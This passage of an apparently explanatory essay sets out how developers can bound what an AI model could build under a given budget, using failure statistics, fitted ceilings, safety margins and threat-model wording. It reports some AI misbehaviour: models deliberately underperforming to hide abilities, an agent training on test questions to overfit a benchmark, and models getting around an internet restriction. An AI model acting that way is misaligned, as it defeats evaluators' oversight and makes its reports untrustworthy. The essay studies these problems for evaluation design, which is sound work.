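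1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The upper limit on the success rate is 9.5% after 30 failures and 22.1% after 12. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026) gives both figures for an optimisation experiment with no successes, and explicitly does not treat the result as evidence of impossibility. The limit is approximately 3/n after n failures, which is known as the rule of three and goes back to the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. They warned in 1983 that seeing no events does not justify concluding that there is no risk, as *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) notes.

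A budget often covers more than one run. If it covers k runs and the user can recognise a success, the upper limit on the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(k/n).

| Failures in the test, with no success | Upper limit for a user who can afford 1 run | Upper limit for a user who can afford 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | 91.8% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

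After 30 failures, a user with $300 could still have up to a 63% chance of success. For a user with $900, which is what the whole test cost, the limit is 95%. It is that high because the 30 failures together amount to one failed attempt with a $900 budget, which is weak evidence that another such attempt would fail.

Rare successes are easy to miss. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful output once in a thousand prompts. A well-known set of 313 test prompts would elicit no harmful output from it 73% of the time. Even the largest of the eight sets reviewed, with 2,100 prompts, would miss the problem more than 5% of the time. If a model gives no harmful output on 2,100 prompts, that result supports an upper limit of 0.14% on its rate of harmful outputs. The paper recommends that laboratories report such limits.

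The formula also assumes that the runs are independent and that the testers chose the number of runs in advance. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns that items with a shared prompt history can break the first assumption, and that testers who decide when to stop by looking at the results need a different method. If thirty runs with the same instructions all fail because of one misleading sentence in those instructions, they provide little more evidence than a single run.

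However good the statistics are, the limit applies only to the agent, tools, instructions and budget tested. Two failures are enough to reject a 90% success rate for one procedure, but somebody may find a better one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in exploiting one kind of software flaw 5% of the time. With new scaffolding, the same model succeeded 71% of the time on its first attempt and every time when it could try repeatedly. Ten thousand more runs with the old scaffolding would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

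### Giving a stronger builder the same budget

A developer can try to account for untested methods by giving the task to more skilled people. Suppose the claim is that a clerk with Claude, $100 and 20 free hours can't build a small model that translates business letters into Greek as well as a professional. The developer gives the same resources to a team of two translators and an experienced programmer. If their model falls well short of a professional, the clerk's presumably will too.

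The argument assumes that the team can do everything the clerk can, and that the team came close to the best result possible with its budget. The first assumption holds if the team has all the clerk's resources as well as more skilled hours, because its budget b′ is then larger than the clerk's budget b, and C(M, b, S, p) is contained in C(M, b′, S, p). The second could fail if the team worked poorly or chose a bad plan, so the developer should use several teams, or let one team continue until its gains become small.

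A stronger builder's results may not set an upper limit on what a model could build if that builder doesn't use the model. For example, an evaluator who used the makers' own tuned models as a ceiling for PostTrainBench would have set it too low for function calling. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded that ceiling, even though the makers had far more staff and computing than any agent had, because it needed only a narrow model and the makers had built general ones.

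Using a stronger AI model in place of the tested one has a similar weakness, because no model is better at everything. GPT-5.4, for example, did no better than the older GPT-5.2 at training small models. A company testing its best model may also have no stronger model to use.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think that evaluators could in principle assess misuse this way, provided they are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Evaluators can gain an advantage by using versions of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the task. They lose this advantage if somebody steals the model's parameters or the developer publishes them, because attackers can then do the same. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, but they may not match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate.

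The number of users also matters. A team of three may be more skilled than any one clerk and still get a worse result than the best of 100,000 clerks, because some clerks will be lucky and some will share their scripts. Repeating the exercise every few months helps, since the team can copy whatever the clerks have published by then, but it will still miss what they keep to themselves.

### Starting from the cheapest known cost

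If the cheapest known way to do a task costs $20,000, a user with $1,000 probably can't do it. This evidence is easy to collect and doesn't depend on whether the tested model performs as well as it can.

The lowest known cost, however, is an upper limit on the lowest possible cost, and the developer needs a lower limit. The argument therefore assumes that people have searched hard enough for cheaper methods that no much cheaper one remains. This is plausible when thousands of companies have paid for the same thing for years and competed on price, but it is a poor assumption when two laboratories have done the task once each and neither was trying to save money.

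Costs can fall a long way even when many companies are competing. In Roodman and Bye's example, the price of answering graduate-level science questions fell by a factor of 750 in under 18 months. A developer who had divided the old price by 100 to be safe would still have set the lower limit on cost too high.

The cost can also fall suddenly when somebody publishes a finished product, so a developer should search for finished products as well as cheaper methods before relying on a known cost. Published costs will also tend to be too high, because people who have found a cheaper method may have kept it secret.

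### Ceilings fitted to thousands of models

A developer can look at what many people have achieved with similar models, rather than relying on one team or one price. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high post-training can raise a model's score for a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected test results for about 5,000 existing language models and evaluated more than 2,000 others themselves. Most were versions that different people had post-trained from a much smaller number of base models.

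For each of six tests, they fitted a curve

q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + βz)),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used in pretraining. The curve starts near y₀, rises and then levels off at y₀ + L. They chose it so that about 98% of the models at each level of compute score below it. To do this, the fitting procedure penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below it, which pushes the curve up towards the best results.

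At 10²⁴ pretraining operations, the curve is at 83% on an instruction-following test, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test), 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions. A developer might conclude that a model with that much pretraining is unlikely to score far above 42% on the science questions, whatever post-training it gets.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the curves hold over time by fitting them to models from one period and comparing them with models from the next. For four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many of the newer models scored above the curve. The estimated ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% in mathematics and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro between the earliest and latest dates in the data. A claim about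 the limits of small models in mathematics would have been badly wrong if it relied on the early ceiling.

They warn that the true boundary may lie above their estimate. The curve will be too low if a kind of model or training method that is rare in the data does consistently better. A new method could also raise the boundary without more compute. Their framework can detect such a shift once newer models exceed the curve, but by then an inability claim based on the curve is already false.

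The choice of 98% is also a problem for inability claims. If 50 people post-train similar models and each has a 2% chance of ending up above the curve, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Zhang and colleagues chose not to fit the maximum because it depends on how many people have tried and a single odd result can determine it. One version of a 1-billion-parameter model scored 48% on the mathematics problems, while the next best version scored 8%. They did not investigate why, and the high score may come from training on the test questions. Someone planning a product can sensibly ignore that model, but a developer who wants to claim that nobody can reach 40% with a 1-billion-parameter model has to find out whether the result is real.

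The curves also leave out most of the budget, since they show pretraining compute but not post-training spending. They therefore can't distinguish what $100 of post-training achieves from what $1 million achieves. They also show only what a model does itself after post-training, not what it could build.

They are more useful for judging what somebody builds. Suppose a user has $1,000 and must train a language model from scratch. That buys 365 hours on an H100 at the mid-October price. If the chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the total is about 5 × 10²⁰, and the curve at that level gives a rough idea of the best score to expect. But if somebody has publicly released a base model pretrained with 10²⁴ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many, the user can start from that model. The relevant point on the curve is then the one for the best public model that the user can afford to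 run and modify.

They also found that untuned base models already score close to the curve on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there, but score far below it on mathematics and instruction-following. Developers can therefore treat a low score before post-training as much stronger evidence of a lasting limit on MMLU-Pro than on a mathematics test.

### A task that needs something outside the budget

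Some tasks are out of reach for any builder because something necessary is missing. Suppose a museum tosses a coin 20 times, seals the results in an envelope and offers a prize to anyone who can write them down. Without seeing inside the envelope, no model and no program it builds can have more than a one in 2²⁰ chance (about one in a million) of getting them all right, however much compute it uses or however good its method is.

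This is the strongest of these arguments where it applies, because it requires no assumption about the model's skill. It holds only if the task needs the missing thing, nothing in the budget or the public stock can replace it, and the people in the threat model can't get it.

An input that seems necessary often has a substitute. A user who can't get expert-written training examples may be able to generate adequate ones with another model. A researcher without access to individual census records may be able to work out much of what they contain from published tables. People who once needed a laboratory to measure a protein's shape can often get a usable prediction from a program such as AlphaFold3.

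Evaluators can also think they have removed an input that is still present, as with the table labels that Claude had memorised. A claim that a system has no internet access is false if the system gets around the restriction, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

Physical materials are usually safer to rely on than data because nobody can copy them. If a task needs a piece of a particular meteorite and one museum owns all of it, the developer has to check only that museum's security and loans. A single leak, however, can make a dataset permanently public. Somebody has to keep guarding either kind of input for as long as the claim is meant to hold.

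### Why proofs rarely help

A mathematical proof that a task takes more steps than the budget allows would be better than a ceiling based on experience, but such proofs are scarce. To show that a problem needs a certain number of steps, a mathematician has to rule out every program that uses fewer, including those based on ideas nobody has had yet. For most practical problems, researchers can prove little more than that a program needs time to read its input.

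Stronger results usually hold only for programs that are restricted in what they may do. A standard example is 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Methods that learn about the list only by testing simple sums of three numbers at a time need on the order of n² tests. If a method may combine six numbers in each test, about n·(log n)² tests are enough. The n² proof is therefore not enough to show that a model can't build a faster program, because that claim has to hold for every kind of method.

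Researchers have often used *hardness assumptions* in place of proofs. These are unproved statements that have survived many attempts to refute them. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and about n³ for all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two places in a network of n places. Decades of work had produced only small improvements that left the exponents at 2 and 3. The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses held that no method could lower these exponents, and researchers used them to argue that many other problems were hard too. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, by Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, still described the 3SUM hypothesis as central to the field and spoke of a "long-standing barrier".

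In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) disproved both hypotheses by showing that 3SUM can be solved in at most about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in at most about n^2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had found the method while working on a different task, verifying and improving some cryptographic constructions. It worked without human input in a single session of 16 million output tokens. At Claude Fable 5's average price per token in August, that many tokens would cost about $320, although output tokens usually cost more than the average and Anthropic doesn't sell the internal model.

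Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who are leading experts on these problems, had tried similar approaches with other mathematical identities before the discovery, without success. A developer who had treated their failure as an upper limit on what an AI model could find would have set the limit too low.

The improvement is tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 would save about 1.6% of the steps if nothing else changed, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers for the saving to reach half. The new method is probably far slower than the old one on any real list, because the formula leaves out constant factors that the researchers call "enormous". An earlier claim that a user with a certain budget couldn't solve 3SUM for a given list would almost certainly still be true.

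Later in October, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172* by Majdoddin (2026) lowered the exponents further, to about 1.9945 and 2.9945. Majdoddin worked with publicly available Claude models. The saving in the 3SUM exponent is now about seven times as large, which for a billion numbers means about 11% fewer steps than the original quadratic method, again ignoring constant factors. In November, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* by Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026) gave a different method for whole numbers that takes about five pages to explain. The paper also refuted the corresponding hypothesis for sums of five, seven or any larger odd number of terms, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to do.

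Hardness assumptions can also fail together. Researchers had shown that a fast method for one of these problems would give fast methods for many others, and had taken this as evidence that all of them were hard. After October, one discovery led through these links to faster methods for dozens of problems, from comparing tree-shaped data to packing a knapsack. Likewise, if a developer's ceilings for ten tasks all depend on the assumption that small models can't do good mathematics, one new training method could invalidate all ten. Other hardness assumptions, including one about a general logic problem called CNF-SAT, are unaffected so far.

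Even a true hardness assumption of this kind would be of little use to a developer, because it describes how the number of steps grows in the worst case as n becomes very large, while a user has one particular list of a fixed size. Most tasks in inability claims, such as writing a good translation, also lack the exact mathematical definition required for a proof.

### Setting a safety margin

None of these ceilings is certain, so a developer should leave a margin between the ceiling and the claim. The margin has to cover better methods, longer chains of building, and models that underperform on purpose.

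**Better methods.** Testers can estimate the allowance for better methods by taking a model tested a year ago, giving it the old budget and today's methods, and measuring how far the result exceeds the old ceiling. Zhang and colleagues checked their curves on later models for a similar reason. If the same result now takes a third of the money, the allowance should be at least a factor of 3. Testing several old models is better than testing one, because improvements are uneven. The jump from 5% to 71% with new scaffolding was far larger than the few points that better workflows added in the post-training studies.

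A test may give a model time to build only one tool, while a user may let it build a chain of tools, each helping to build the next. All the spending counts against a single budget, which limits the chain's length, but the chain can still go further than the test did. Suppose each step costs $10 and works 80% of the time. A chain of ten steps without checks succeeds only 11% of the time. If the model can check each step and repeat the ones that fail, the whole chain succeeds at an average cost of $125. Testers who see long chains fail should therefore ask whether a simple check would have prevented the failure.

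Evaluators can also measure how much each step adds. If three steps add 8, 4 and 2 points and every later gain is half the one before, all further steps add at most 2 points in total. In general, if each gain is a fraction f of the last one and f is below 1, the remaining gains add up to the last gain times f/(1 − f). If the gains are not shrinking, evaluators cannot use the test to set a ceiling for longer chains. Barnett and Thiergart raise a related problem with systems that narrowly fail at every part of a task. Such a system looks safe in the test, but a small improvement during the actual work could make it capable of every part at once.

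**Deliberate underperformance.** Fine-tuning a model on good examples of a task can reveal abilities it was hiding. To test how well this works, testers can train a copy of the model to do badly on purpose, then apply their usual methods without knowing its real score. If the copy can score 80% but they only get it to 70%, their other results may be at least 10 points too low. A model that hides an ability for its own reasons may resist fine-tuning better than a copy trained to hide it, so this check is imperfect. Barnett and Thiergart add that fine-tuning works only where people can supply the examples, which they can't do for a task no human knows how to do.

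If a model successfully hides most of its ability, no fixed number of points added to its score will reliably make up the difference. It is safer to use evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as what experts achieved without the model or the fact that users can't get a necessary input.

The example below applies the allowances for methods and chains to the cost of the cheapest known route, $20,000. It assumes that testers missed methods that would cut the cost to a third, that longer chains would halve the reduced cost, and that prices fall 13-fold a year, the fastest of the market estimates.

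| Allowance | Divide by | Cost that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $20,000 |
| Better methods that the testers missed | 3 | $6,667 |
| Longer chains as well | 2 | $3,333 |
| Three months of falling prices as well | 1.9 | $1,755 |
| Six months of falling prices instead of three | 3.6 | $924 |

A claim about users with $1,000 would hold for about five and a half months, so the developer should set an earlier end date or test again before then. The factors of 3 and 2 are illustrations, and a developer has to justify each one. The market estimate already includes some progress in methods, so the first factor should cover only what the testers could have used on the day of the test. Counting the same improvement twice would make the claim too cautious, which is usually less serious than making it not cautious enough.

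Testers can build in a margin by giving their own team a larger budget than users have. If the team fails with $10,000, the claim that users with $1,000 would also fail has a tenfold margin.

### Whether any such limit can be trusted

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testing cannot set an upper limit on a model's abilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out everything the model can do. Further training, new scaffolding or a different way of using the model may always reveal more. They also criticise the safety buffers in some AI companies' policies. Under these policies, a company tests for a weaker ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, and counts on having time to react. But the gap may be shorter than the time between tests, or both abilities may appear at once, for example because a single improvement in elicitation raises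 both.

The same criticism applies to the margins in the table. The factor of 3 is based on past improvements in methods, and the next improvement may be larger. The list of methods, chains and hidden abilities may also be incomplete, since testers can't allow for a route they have never thought of.

One reply is that a developer rarely needs a limit that holds for every user, every budget and all time. It may need to know only whether people with $1,000 and no special access can do one task in the next three months. They are much less likely to be able to if the cheapest route costs $20,000, an expert team failed with $10,000, and the task needs records that only approved researchers can see. These facts aren't proof, but each would have to be misleading for a different reason. The acceptable chance of error depends on the harm. A museum that wants to keep machine translations out of its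 contest can accept a 5% chance of being wrong, but that would be far too high if the harm were a catastrophe.

Barnett and Thiergart accept part of this. They say that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people can get out of a model, not its full potential. Their objection is strongest for a system acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found. A team of experts can stand in for someone less skilled, such as a clerk, but not for a system that is better than they are.

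Fewer of these arguments hold for stronger models. What expert teams can build is no longer an upper limit once the model outperforms them, and the resources that known methods require become a poor guide when the model can find new methods by itself, as Anthropic's model did with 3SUM. Curves fitted to older models may not apply to it. The argument from a missing input holds up best, as long as people can keep that input from the model and its users. Developers should put little weight on a claim that such a model can't build something if the claim depends only on failed attempts and fitted upper limits.

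How long the limit has to last also depends on whether the developer can reverse the decision. A company that offers a model as a service can rely on a three-month limit, because it can add safeguards or withdraw the model when the limit expires. For an open-weight model, the limit has to last as long as people use the model. With the same allowances as in the table, a task that costs $20,000 today would cost about $20 after two years.

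## Stating the budget in a threat model

A developer who has worked out a limit, a margin and an end date still has to write them down in a form that somebody else can check. Most of an inability claim fits into one sentence:

*As of DATE, ACTOR using MODEL, with no more than LIMITS and anything public on that date, and with PERSON OR SYSTEM choosing the method, has less than a PROBABILITY chance of TASK, as judged by TEST.*

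The developer then adds the evidence, the safety margin, an expiry date and the events that would require a review before that date. The examples below come from a claim that a clerk with Claude can't build a small model that translates business letters into Greek.

| Item | What the developer writes | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who is trying, with what skills, and how many such people there are | Nobody can judge whether the limits are realistic. A budget that suits one clerk is far too small for a translation agency. |
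| Task and success test | What has to exist at the end, and who or what grades it | The developer can call any translation bad, so no result could prove the claim false. |
| Limits | A figure for compute, tokens, data, labor, elapsed time and money, and a list of permitted access | A resource without a limit can replace the others. If labor has none, the clerk can hire a translator. |
| Public stock | The date, and the best public models, data and programs the testers found | When somebody finds a free Greek translator online, nobody can tell whether it was there on the day of the test. |
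| Strategy | Whether the model, the user or an expert chooses the method | A failure may come from a bad plan that a programmer would have avoided. |
| Reliability | The chance of success that counts, and over how many tries | If one attempt in twenty works, one reader will say the clerk can do it and another will say the clerk can't. |
| Evidence | The tests, the number of runs, the resources used and the best result | Readers can't distinguish one failed run from thirty. |
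| Margin | The gap between the best result the developer expects and the success threshold | A slightly better training script makes the claim false. |
| Expiry date | The day the claim lapses unless somebody renews it | People keep relying on the claim after the task has become cheap. |
| Reopening events | Changes that require a new test before the expiry date | The developer can wait for the expiry date even after an obvious change. |

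The actor should come first because the limits have to describe what that actor has. A developer who starts with the test tends to choose whatever budget is convenient to run. Rank and colleagues allowed ten hours on one chip because that was practical for a large benchmark, and they point out that real post-training projects look different. Anyone who copies that limit into a threat model has to explain why the actor would stop after ten hours.

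### Current practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* already covers several of these items. Developers who follow it must elicit a model's abilities at least as well as the people who might misuse it could, and test it with the tools and scaffolding they expect users to have. Their testers need enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and usually at least 20 working days. The developer's report to the EU's AI Office must describe the testers' resources, the safety margin and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold.

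The Code also recognises that models can build things. It lists access to tools, other AI models and computing power as possible sources of risk, along with the ability to automate AI research. It says that humans could lose control of a system that creates or improves AI models by itself. But it doesn't specify how much misusers can spend. Without that figure, a developer can't show that its testers could spend as much, and two developers who both follow the Code could test with budgets that differ by a factor of a thousand.

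Developers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, so each report in effect has an expiry date. One exemption applies when a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. Whether it applies can depend on how "capabilities" is defined. If the word covers only what the model does by itself, a model with the same parameters and tools has the same capabilities as before. But if it means C(M, b, S, p), the model's capabilities grow whenever somebody publishes a useful program. A separate rule partly closes this gap by requiring developers to update the report whenever they have reason to think their risk assessment is materially inaccurate.

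The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* comes closer to stating a budget in some places. Meta tests a model with the tools and scaffolding available in the planned deployment, and may also look at what it could do in combination with other models. It gives agents a generous number of tokens, up to the model's context window or until their performance levels off. Meta promises to report the time and resources its testers used. When it assesses misuse, it may consider costs and access to computing, restricted materials or laboratories.

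A token budget suits an agent that works mainly by writing. An agent that trains a model may use few tokens but many chip-hours. Testers could let it write until its score levelled off and still miss what it could build on a rented cluster. The score may also level off because of the particular agent being tested. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten hours, long after Claude Opus 4.5 had levelled off.

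Meta's threat scenarios distinguish actors by skill and resources, but they describe resources with phrases such as "well-resourced" and "extensive resources", which don't show whether a group has $100,000 or $10 million.

One of Meta's thresholds includes a budget, stated as a number of attempts. For two kinds of cyberattack, a model stays at the lowest risk level if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple security puzzles in every category, with ten tries at each puzzle. If all the puzzles were equally hard, a model that solved 75% of them in ten tries would have about a 13% chance per try, and would solve 99.9% of them in 50 tries. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, and extra tries help less when some are far too hard for the model. The threat model still needs to give a reason for choosing ten tries, since attackers can often make more.

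Meta also treats a model's ability to do AI research autonomously as a route to losing control, because new abilities might then appear faster than the company could test them. This threat model covers models that build other models inside Meta, with Meta's resources. A threat model for what a customer could build with a few hundred dollars needs to state its own budget.

### A worked claim

A harmless example would be the claim that GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, cannot produce a 4-billion-parameter model that scores above 50% on GPQA within ten hours on one H100. GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions used in PostTrainBench.

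Rank and colleagues highlighted an agent that got Gemma-3-4B to 33%, slightly above the 31% of Google's own version. Later agents have done a little better. *TrainExplorer* reports 34.0% for Sol with Qwen3-4B, and its highest score is 35.7%, for GPT-5.4 with the same base model and the written procedures of Yu and colleagues.

Even so, the claim as worded is almost certainly false, because the agent could train the model on the test questions. One agent, MiniMax M2.5, loaded all 448 questions, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a script comment that the aim was to overfit. A model that memorised the answers can pass 50% without being any better at science. The success test therefore has to rule this out, ideally by using new questions of the same kind.

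The wording has two smaller problems. It covers only models with 4 billion parameters, although most users would be just as happy with a smaller model that scored as well. It also omits the scoring conditions, which can change the results a great deal. On function calling, the official Qwen3-4B scores 95% in *TrainExplorer* but 63% in *RSI-Master* (2026), which describes another system for automatic post-training. *RSI-Master* reports that its system beat the other agents it tested on GPQA, but a developer would have to score the resulting model under the same conditions as the 35.7% before comparing the two.

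With the gaps filled, the claim looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, working alone after one written instruction |
| Task and success test | A model with at most 4 billion parameters that answers at least 225 of the 448 questions correctly under PostTrainBench's scoring script, without training on them |
| Compute and time | One H100 for ten hours, start to finish |
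| Tokens and money | No cap on Sol's own tokens, and no other spending |
| Data | Anything public except the test questions, and nothing written by a stronger model |
| Labor | None after the start |
| Access | Open internet, but Sol may not train or submit a finished model |
| Public stock | As of 1 December 2026, including PostTrainBench's four base models |
| Strategy | Sol chooses |
| Reliability | Less than a 10% chance of success in one run |
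| Evidence | Published scores of 26.9% to 34.0% with the four base models, plus 29 new runs without a success |
| Margin | About 4 percentage points, after allowing for a better workflow |
| Expiry date | 1 March 2027 |
| Reopening events | An agent passes 42% within these limits, or somebody releases a better base model of this size |

The 29 new runs are hypothetical, but the developer would need them. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%, and it takes 29 failures in a row to bring that limit below 10%. At the mid-October price, the chip time for 29 runs would cost about $795.

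The scores are more informative than a count of failures. Sol's best published score is 16 points below the threshold. Rank and colleagues found that the standard deviation of GPQA scores between runs was 5.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 5.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, so a lucky run alone is unlikely to close the gap.

A better workflow could close most of the gap. With Qwen3-4B, GPT-5.4 scored 24.0% in ordinary Codex and 35.7% with the procedures of Yu and colleagues, a gain of almost 12 points. The same gain would take Sol to about 46%, leaving a margin of 4 points, or roughly 20 questions. Sol might gain less than this, since the same procedures lowered GPT-5.4's score with Gemma from 29.5% to 23.0%, but a developer arguing that a model lacks the capability should assume the larger gain. On this evidence the claim is probably true, but only by a small margin, and no one should rely on it for more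 than about three months.

### How the verdict changes with the budget

Suppose Sol may download and use finished models. Alibaba's official Qwen3-4B answers 200 of the 448 questions correctly, or 44.6%, so Sol would still fail by submitting it unchanged. But Sol could train it further, and would need only 25 more correct answers to pass.

Sol might also find a better model. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* discusses a 3-billion-parameter model that scores 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of 198 of the 448 questions. That is about 139 correct answers, so the model would need 86 of the other 250, or 34%, to pass. It would get about 62 of those 250 by guessing. If people could download this model on the date of the claim, Sol could very probably succeed for a few dollars, and the claim would be false.

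VibeThinker-3B matters even if Sol can't download it, because it shows that a model of this size can do well on such questions. The developer therefore can't argue that 4 billion parameters are too few. Raschka notes that the report on the model doesn't disclose the total GPU hours, so the training recipe might need a hundred times Sol's budget or much more.

A budget 100 times larger would be a thousand hours on an H100, or about $2,740. Sol could use those hours for one long project, or for a hundred separate ten-hour runs, keeping only the best model. The 29 failures are almost no evidence about the best of a hundred runs, since even a 1% success rate per run would give a 63% chance of at least one success.

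A long project might do even better. TrainExplorer's GPQA score was still rising in the second half of its ten hours, so more time would probably help a system with a good workflow. An agent working alone might stop early, but a person could restart it or give it a better plan. No run in these studies came close to a thousand hours, so the developer has no good evidence for the claim at this budget and should not make it.

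Suppose Sol has another $100 to buy training data from a stronger model, in the form of worked solutions to science problems. Ten thousand solutions of 3,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens. At August prices, they would cost $15 from a typical popular model or $600 from Claude Fable 5.

Most published scores reveal little about the effect of such data because, according to *ANDES* (2026), agents usually look for existing datasets online. The ANDES tool instead generates examples aimed at the trained model's weaknesses, but when GLM-4.7 used it to train Qwen3-4B, the resulting GPQA score was only 30.2%. So generated data doesn't guarantee a high score, though a stronger teacher might write better solutions. VibeThinker-3B was also trained partly on synthetic data, but Raschka says nobody can tell how much of the gain came from it. Because the margin is only 4 points, the developer should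 withdraw the claim for this budget until testers have tried a strong teacher.

Falling token prices don't affect the original claim, because its budget is ten hours on an H100. But in the version with $100 for training data, the money would cover the $600 dataset once token prices had fallen sixfold. That would take less than a year at the fastest of the market estimates and more than three years at Zhu's rate.

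Better methods affect both versions. If training algorithms improve threefold in a year, ten hours will achieve what thirty do now. New base models may also start from a higher score. The claim could then be false in December 2027 even if every price stayed the same, so the developer needs an expiry date whether the limits are in hours or in dollars.

### Reporting several budgets

These changes would be easier to see if the developer reported results for several budgets from the start. A simple plan is to test at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 chip-hours, with fewer runs at the higher levels because each run uses more compute.

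| Chip-hours per run | Rental per run | Runs | Total rental | Upper limit on the success rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.74 | 29 | $79 | 9.8% |
| 10 | $27.40 | 29 | $795 | 9.8% |
| 100 | $274 | 5 | $1,370 | 45.1% |
| 1,000 | $2,740 | 1 | $2,740 | 95.0% |

The whole plan costs about $5,000 in chip rental. The single 1,000-hour run would prove almost nothing if it failed, but a success would show that the task is possible at that budget, so the developer would know not to extend the claim to 1,000 hours.

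Testers can save money by recording the best score after each hour of a long run, as *TrainExplorer* does for three of the tests. But the score after one hour may differ from the result for a one-hour budget, because an agent that knows it has ten hours may spend the first one searching for data, whereas an agent with only one hour would start training at once.

The developer should also vary the other limits, but testing every combination would be far too expensive. The developer can instead start with the budget in the threat model and change one resource at a time, adding $100 of training data in one test and ten hours of an expert's advice in another. Resources that are more useful together should be tested together, since a large dataset, for example, may be useless without the chip time to train on it.

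For each budget, the report can state that somebody has done the task, that the developer argues nobody will, or that the answer is unknown. A company deciding how to release a model needs to see the unknown cases, though developers may be tempted to leave them out. For the GPQA claim, the developer can defend an answer for ten chip-hours but doesn't have one for a thousand. If the people in the threat model can get a thousand chip-hours, the original claim doesn't help, however strong the evidence for it.

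### Spotting a limit chosen for its result

In the run that Rank and colleagues traced, Claude's last round of training finished after the nine-hour mark and raised Gemma's HumanEval score from 28.7% to 37.3%. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could set the limit at nine hours and truthfully report that Claude did not raise the score to 35%. With a ten-hour limit, the same run would count as reaching 35%.

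A reviewer can catch a budget that is set too low by asking whether the verdict would change if each limit doubled. If it would, the developer has to show that the people in the threat model can't get twice as much. The reviewer can also look at the scores over time, since a score that was still rising at the end suggests that the time limit determined the result.

The reviewer should then compare the test's limits with the actor's resources. Someone with $1,000 could pay for about 36 ten-hour runs, so if a claim about that person is based on a single run, the developer has tested a much poorer actor than the threat model describes. A large allowance of one resource can hide a tight limit on another. If a test allows unlimited tokens and a week of elapsed time but only one chip-hour, the agent will run out of chip time long before it needs the rest.

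The choice of task can bias the result in the same way. The models that Sol trained did far better on function calling than on competition mathematics, so a developer who tested only mathematics could make Sol look almost useless at building models. The reviewer should ask why the proxy task resembles the real one and whether the developer ran other tasks without reporting them.

Stating when the limits were set also helps. If the developer gave an outside evaluator the limits and the success threshold before testing began, nobody can have chosen them to fit the results. If the limits shrink from one model's report to the next, the developer should explain why, particularly when falling prices let the people in the threat model afford more.

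A developer can also have a good reason to drop an inconvenient budget. Rank and colleagues, for example, reported dropping their 20-hour runs and explained why. A reviewer can accept such a change if the developer gives the reason and any results obtained before it.

### Whether to publish the figures

Some developers may object that publishing budgets would help people who want to misuse their models. Suppose a company reports that its model can't do a harmful task for $1,000 but can for $20,000. Someone planning that task then knows how much money to raise and that the attempt is likely to succeed. Customers and developers could also game published limits. If the company watches for customers who spend more than $1,000 on a project, a customer can split the work among several accounts. Another developer might train its model to do badly on the published tests, or copy the most lenient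 budget in the industry.

These are good reasons to withhold some details, but they don't justify leaving out the budget. Nobody can check the claim "The model cannot do this" without a budget, and a developer who never states a limit can dismiss any later success as the work of someone with unusual resources. Secrecy also makes gaming easier in one respect, because outsiders can't notice a nine-hour limit if the developer doesn't disclose it.

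Current rules already allow different versions of a report. Under the Code of Practice, the AI Office gets the full report, except what national security law requires a developer to remove. The public gets a summary where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and developers may remove details that would weaken their safeguards. Meta withholds the detailed steps in its threat scenarios and promises to explain its redactions as far as it safely can. It also hides some of its tests from the teams that train its models, which makes it harder for those teams to train models specifically to pass them.

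Meta publishes the 75% threshold and the ten tries for its simple security puzzles, so outsiders can argue about whether ten tries are enough without seeing the puzzles or any solution. The public version of a budget could similarly include the actor, the limits, the date, the required reliability, the expiry date and the number of failed runs. Only regulators and outside evaluators would receive the methods, the test tasks and the cost of any successful route.

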